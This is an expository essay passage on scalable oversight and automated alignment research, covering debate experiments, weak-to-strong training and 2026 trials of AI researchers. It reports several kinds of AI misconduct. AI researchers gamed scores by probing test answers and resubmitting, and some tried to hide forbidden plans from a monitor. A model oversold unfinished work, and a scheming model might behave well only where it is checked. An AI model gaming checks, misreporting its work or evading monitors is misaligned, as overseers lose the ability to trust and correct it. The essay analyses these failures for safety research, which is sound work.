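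In an idealised model with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial-time checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe this class is larger than NP, which contains the problems the judge could settle from a single written certificate. In the first experiment, which was much simpler, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when debaters chose the pixels.

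These results assume that the honest debater can find the false step. A dishonest debater may be able to produce an argument so tangled that neither side can find the error. Debate also doesn't remove the judge's biases. If she systematically believes a certain kind of false statement, both debaters have a reason to use such statements.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. Debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, probably because the debaters quoted the relevant parts. The gains were smaller or absent when the judge could see everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore gave the judge the whole problem and a proposed solution. One model wrote the solution and argued for it, and a critic from the same model could agree or disagree. They compared this setup with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only from the model that wrote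 the solution.

They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with answers that a program could check. Their score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
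| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right solutions about as often as before. For training, reducing mistaken approvals is more useful than reducing mistaken rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

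Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was only about as good as the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking after a critic's input. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so with only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability.

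A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer with similar tasks could therefore save money by using a critic instead of a full debate. But the experiment doesn't test whether a critic or a debate would help on tasks like experiment design, where no program can confirm that the critic is right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each participant first chose between a true statement and a false one, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

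Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. The debate result is encouraging, but the judges were still wrong about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The percentages also suggest that only about 90 people judged the debates in this comparison, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but they report a p-value of 1.0 for this rise, so it could easily be chance.

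Weighted voting among several human judges raised their accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion was less dependable. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so a skilled advocate for the false statement had more chances to mislead them than to help. Carro and colleagues also always made one debater defend the false statement, whereas the critic in the other study could agree with a correct solution. This may explain part of the difference between the studies.

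Most of these experiments tested debate only as an aid to judging, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used it to train models. One model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite work in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

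### Breaking a task into parts

A judge may also be able to assess a large piece of work in parts. Leike described one version, *recursive reward modelling*, as a series of levels. At level one, people can judge the work alone, so developers can train an assistant on it in the ordinary way. At level two, people need that assistant's help. For example, they can't review a large program by themselves, but can check each bug the assistant reports. An assistant trained on level-two work can then help them judge level three, and so on.

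People can't directly check an assistant above level one, so they need to know when to trust it. Leike worried that a model might understand the levels better than its trainers do. If it recognised a level-four task during level-three training, it could do anything, because nobody could judge the result.

Errors also add up when a task is broken into parts. If an overall verdict depends on ten parts and a judge is right about each 95 per cent of the time, she will be right about all ten only about 60 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. Breaking up the task still helps if she would be right less often when judging the whole task at once.

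*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that reduces the number of parts to judge by having AI systems narrow a disagreement down to simpler points that a weak judge can check. The systems cooperate instead of trying to win because, according to the study, adversarial persuasion is too demanding for weak judges. The method depends on the systems disagreeing, so a mistake they share leaves no disagreement to resolve.

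Bowkis and colleagues doubt that any existing method of this kind is enough for the hardest tasks. Most methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, but experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how relevant an experiment is to a conclusion. The uncertainties in these judgments may also be correlated, which makes the judgments difficult to combine.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

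If nobody can provide reliable judgments, a strong model might still learn something useful from unreliable ones. Collin Burns and colleagues tested this in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023), using a weak model in place of the human judge. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and then trained a stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes. To see how well the stronger model could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct labels.

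They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the weak supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student reaches 84 per cent, the PGR is 24/30 = 0.8. A student that merely copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

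A student model can outperform its supervisor because it may already have learned the task in earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. As with rewards, random mistakes in the labels do less harm than systematic ones.

GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2 and its training included an extra term that favoured its own confident answers. When models had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, ordinary training typically recovered only about 10 per cent. This is discouraging for hard-to-judge work, because predicting these preferences is closer to it than most of the language tasks were.

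The PGR is also a poor guide to the size of the improvement. If the supervisor scores 88 per cent, the student scores 89.6 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is again 0.8, but the student has gained only 1.6 points. Calculating the PGR requires correct answers, so researchers can measure it only on tasks that someone can judge. A strong model may also imitate human mistakes more easily than a weak model's mistakes, because its training data contains so much human writing.

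### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

A developer might not need any of these methods if training a model on enough checkable tasks also improved it on hard-to-judge ones. Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, February 2026).

Amodei compared reinforcement learning with the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had specifically taught it, such as roughly continuing the pattern when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices. He thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other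 tasks. He said the purpose of these tasks is to produce general ability rather than to cover every skill.

Patel objected that Amodei's emphasis on checkable tasks suggested a lack of confidence that the models generalise. Amodei replied that "substantial generalization" from checkable to uncheckable tasks was already happening. But he said his one fundamental doubt was about tasks like planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he turned out to be wrong, he expected models to master all the checkable tasks and many, but not all, of the others.

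People often cite writing as evidence for his view, since models write well although no program can check prose. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to judge, so models may have learned to write well from training on similar writing tasks with human feedback or AI critiques, rather than on mathematics and code. Such training wouldn't help with a task on which human feedback is unreliable.

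The reply weakens one piece of evidence for transfer, but it isn't evidence that transfer fails. Amodei's analogy with GPT-2 is also imperfect. GPT-2 became more general by learning from text of nearly every kind, including stories and advice. A broad set of checkable tasks excludes the tasks that nobody can check, so the model would have to generalise to a kind of task missing from its training set.

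The bug-fixing experiment by Damani and colleagues gives a small reason for caution. Training on tests made the model better at fixing bugs correctly but worse at keeping its fixes small. But the experiment used one small model trained on one kind of task, while Amodei's claim is about large models trained on many. The survey's finding that mixed rewards beat verifiable rewards alone also suggests that transfer is incomplete. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* says that models often do well outside the tasks they trained on, but less well than on those tasks. This middle position seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far.

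Bowkis and colleagues recommend training on an easier task close to the hard one, instead of relying on broad training. For example, to teach a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest, a developer could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks appear to need similar knowledge. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict the results of bad tests. The developer also can't confirm that the skill carried over without judging the experiments the model designs.

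Researchers could test transfer more directly on work that experts can judge but a program can't. They could train one copy of a model only on mathematics and code, train another on experts' judgments as well, and have experts compare the two copies' work without knowing which copy produced it. If the first copy did nearly as well, that would be strong evidence for transfer to tasks that experts can judge. It would be weaker evidence about tasks that experts can't judge either, because nobody could score the same comparison on those tasks.

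## Alignment research as hard-to-judge work

Researchers who try to make AI systems safe often face tasks that even experts can't judge well. Work on making the same systems more capable is usually easier to judge. Researchers can train a model, test it on a benchmark (a standard set of problems), change the training and test it again. Customers provide a second check, because a company whose model can't do useful work will eventually lose revenue. A model may have seen the test problems before, and good marketing can sell a mediocre product, but these checks still tend to reveal large mistakes about capability.

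Bowkis and colleagues explain why alignment lacks such a check. Researchers want to know whether a system would do something harmful once it had the power to cause serious damage, but they can't safely give it that power to find out. They rely instead on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and probes meant to read a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much the results show about the system in real use.

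Mistakes can also have worse consequences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that a developer can repeat a training run that failed to make a model more capable. If a flaw in the safety argument leads a developer to release a dangerous system, there may be no chance to try again.

The contrast is one of degree, since developers can count how often a model flatters users or obeys harmful requests. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they can also test an interpretation with experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Capabilities research is mostly "number go up" work with some normal science, while alignment research includes all three. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's relativity as conceptual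 research, even though it took great conceptual insight, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. An argument about which dangers a future AI system will pose does count, because people need to judge it before they can see whether it was right.

### Incentives in the field

A young researcher who spends a year asking what it would mean for an AI system to have safe goals may have nothing to publish, while one who measures how often ten models lie will have a paper that funders and employers can see is competent. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, complained in "The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem" (2024) that most of the field works on easy problems instead of those that matter most for human survival. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

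Wei Dai, a computer scientist, argued in "Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems" (2025) that company leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving that problem may therefore bring the release forward, even though problems they don't understand remain.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has argued for the opposite emphasis. In "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" (2025), he and his colleagues warned that researchers who don't test their ideas on concrete tasks can easily believe they are making progress when they aren't. They had seen this with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. When the team used them to detect harmful requests, a much simpler method worked better. Anthropic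 similarly argued in "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) that science rarely advances quickly without close contact with what it studies.

Carlsmith expects to need both kinds of work, but he thinks people have a poor record of judging conceptual research. Disagreements in philosophy and over predictions about the distant future last much longer than those in the experimental sciences. A conceptual programme could therefore go wrong for years without anyone being able to prove it.

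The sparse autoencoder case supports Nanda's view, but someone first had to decide that detecting harmful requests was a good test, which takes the kind of judgment Wentworth wants more of. As with Akerlof's claim about economics, nobody can count the research that people abandoned because they couldn't publish it. The two kinds of work also depend on each other more than the dispute suggests. For example, debate between AI systems began mainly as a theoretical proposal, and experimenters have since measured when it helps.

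### Judging the work and judging how it came about

Developers who want AI systems to do alignment research need a way to tell whether the research is good. Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused evaluation*, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused evaluation*, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. A physicist can check the claims in a string theory textbook, while someone who knows no physics can still ask about the authors' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed the book.

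Most judgments combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts the suspect could invent so much detail. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Suppose a manager's code review catches 95 per cent of a programmer's accidental bugs but only 20 per cent of deliberately hidden ones. The review is adequate only if she has good reason to trust the programmer.

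Researchers usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do honest work. They have less reason to think this about an AI system, so they need to check its output more carefully, even if the system is no better at research than the colleague.

Carlsmith describes two ways to learn more about the process. Developers can train a system on problems of difficulty level 1 and test it on level 2, which they can still judge, to get some evidence about how it would do at level 3, which they can't judge. They can also study the system's internal activity for signs of what it is trying to do. The first method fails if the system is *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), because it could behave well only where people can check.

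Carlsmith proposes to start by automating empirical alignment research, which people can judge fairly well, and to use large amounts of it to improve the methods for judging everything else. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. Because the results are already known, this would show how well a method of judging works. He concedes that such tests are harder to run for philosophy-like questions, where people often don't agree on the answer.

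### Leike's case for optimism

Leike, who works at Anthropic, thinks developers can make a lot of progress without solving this problem. In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous in early 2025, when models trained with more reinforcement learning were cheating on software tests and deceiving people.

In an *automated audit*, one AI system tries to lead another into misbehaving, for example by telling it that people are about to shut it down, and a third judges the transcript. Between May and November 2025, successive Claude models misbehaved less and less in these audits, and fairly simple changes to training almost eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. A model may behave better because it recognises a test, though he thinks this explains only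 a small part of the improvement. The audits must also miss some problems, since Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5, which did best in them, often oversold unfinished work.

Leike accepts that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models do. He also reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. But he argues that people can leave aligning a superintelligence to a model that does alignment research as well as they do, provided they have good reason to trust it.

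He adds that researchers can already score much alignment research. They can measure weak-to-strong training by the performance gap recovered (PGR), released models by automated audits, and security measures against misbehaving AI by simulated attacks. For other work, they could write a rubric and keep fixing it. If a model has poor taste in research questions, it could try many of them, and researchers could keep the most interesting results and have it replicate them. This makes choosing a question less important, but somebody still has to recognise which results are interesting.

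Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, objected in the comments on Leike's post that fuzzy judgments are spread throughout research, so nobody can separate them out and check them. Even writing the code for an experiment involves dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. Human science corrects many bad decisions because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistakes.

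Leike replied that people will go on checking the important results for some time, and that most of the small decisions hardly matter. He agreed that improving models on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points of the plan. Suppose a study involves 50 small decisions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If any mistake would spoil the conclusion, about 39 per cent of studies would be spoiled. If only five of the decisions matter, the figure is about 5 per cent. Whether Leike is right therefore depends on how many decisions matter, which neither he nor Pfau has measured, and on whether the people checking would notice mistakes they might have made themselves.

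### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues turn this objection into a broader argument. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI models helps people research the safety of the next. The research leads to an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming. If the estimate is reassuring, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

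Bowkis and colleagues argue that even AI systems with no hidden goals could help produce an assessment that is convincing but wrong. They set aside the possibilities that a scheming model sabotages this plan or that the research fails to find a solution.

Training on people's approval can make an AI system's mistakes more convincing, so the mistakes that remain in its research will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI system doing research might put a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the name could reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Reviewers may also have to hurry because AI systems can produce so much research. If AI systems later design the safety measures too, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses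 it.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. In alignment research, the developer may deploy the model before anyone finds the mistake, which may become obvious only when the model does serious harm.

An assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose ten studies test a system that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each study always reports "safe" for a safe system and reports "safe" half the time for an unsafe one. If the studies are independent, an unsafe system passes all ten with probability 1/1,024. After ten reports of "safe", the chance that the system is unsafe is

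(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work. The assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, in which case every study's result is "safe" whether or not the system is safe. An unsafe system then passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9/1,024 ≈ 0.101, and the chance that the system is unsafe is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 per cent. The table shows how the two cases diverge as the number of studies grows.

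| Studies, all reporting "safe" | Chance of danger if independent | Chance of danger with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 9.1% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely reduce the chance of danger. Replacing five of the original ten with studies that rely on a different assumption would help much more. If that assumption also has a 10 per cent chance of being false, independently of the first, the chance of danger falls to about 1.6 per cent.

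A careful assessor would allow for any shared assumption she knew about. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about shared assumptions nobody has noticed, and about connections that appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

They describe how the plan could fail but don't estimate how likely this is. Human researchers share assumptions too, so the argument that automation makes things worse depends on AI errors being harder to notice than human errors, or more alike. In one experiment they propose, an AI system would hide errors in a collection of papers and people with AI assistance would try to find them, to test whether AI errors are harder to notice.

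### Trials of automated researchers

Three trials in 2026 compared AI systems' research with human experts' work or had experts review it. Two gave the AI systems a clear score to improve: PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and safety benchmarks in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The third, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used open questions that had no score.

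Wen, Leike and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The strong model had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

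That comparison makes the AI researchers look better than they were. They worked for 800 hours in total and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also raised their scores in ways that none of the human researchers had predicted. For example, an AI researcher could change its answer to one test question, resubmit everything and see from the new score which answer was right. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.

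The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but not on code. But when the team tried one of the top-scoring methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved results by only half a point, which could have been chance.

Chen and colleagues, whose study Anthropic supported, set a broader task in August 2026. They chose ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, and gave five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to reduce each one in a small model. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 40 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, it scores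 (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.25. If it closes none of the gap on the third, it scores zero, so a method has to improve results on every benchmark to succeed.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved on the untrained model when tested on benchmarks the AI researchers had never seen, and when applied to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the AI researchers had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't carry over in this way. This fits the earlier finding that using several different measures can reduce distortion that taking more readings of one measure cannot.

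Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The AI systems beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the humans couldn't test or revise their ideas, and the best AI method for each failure was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, while the best human idea was chosen from about four. If all these methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about one. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should build the benchmarks, AI systems should search for promising methods, and people should then refine them.

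They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of it consisted of resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an AI researcher tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods they reported came from an attempt in which they had found cheating, but the monitor may have missed some cases.

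The AI researchers also tended to choose the same approach. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 per cent trained it on preferences between responses. They had read the same survey of earlier research and could see each other's results, so this doesn't prove that copies of a model always think alike, but it is an example of the similarity that worries Pfau and Bowkis. Assigning each copy a different starting direction sped up progress in the trial by Wen and colleagues, but not in this one.

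In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on the same audit, which covered only the ten chosen failures. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, there is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed, so an automated researcher would have no score to improve.

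In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported what happened when Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions without a score. The model had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and extra computing power to answer each of two questions from unpublished conference papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Only the first is close to alignment, but both required the judgment that open-ended research needs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

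The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI researchers had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented computers, but their judgment was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside a model don't show that no such signal exists.

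The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Most human submissions to the conference are also unsuccessful, and two papers are a very small sample. But ordinary disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain such low scores, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

Together, the trials suggest that AI systems do much better research when they have a score to improve. But the tasks also differed in difficulty and in what counted as success, so the trials don't isolate the effect of the score. For example, beating a few tuned methods is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. A cleaner experiment would give the same AI system the same question with and without a score, then have experts review both results without knowing which was which.

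AI reviewers might eventually provide a score for open-ended research. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI researchers could have another copy of the model review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The AI researchers mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could be used to train better researchers, but both papers in the trial were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. They would have to show it some good papers to find out whether it can tell them from bad ones.
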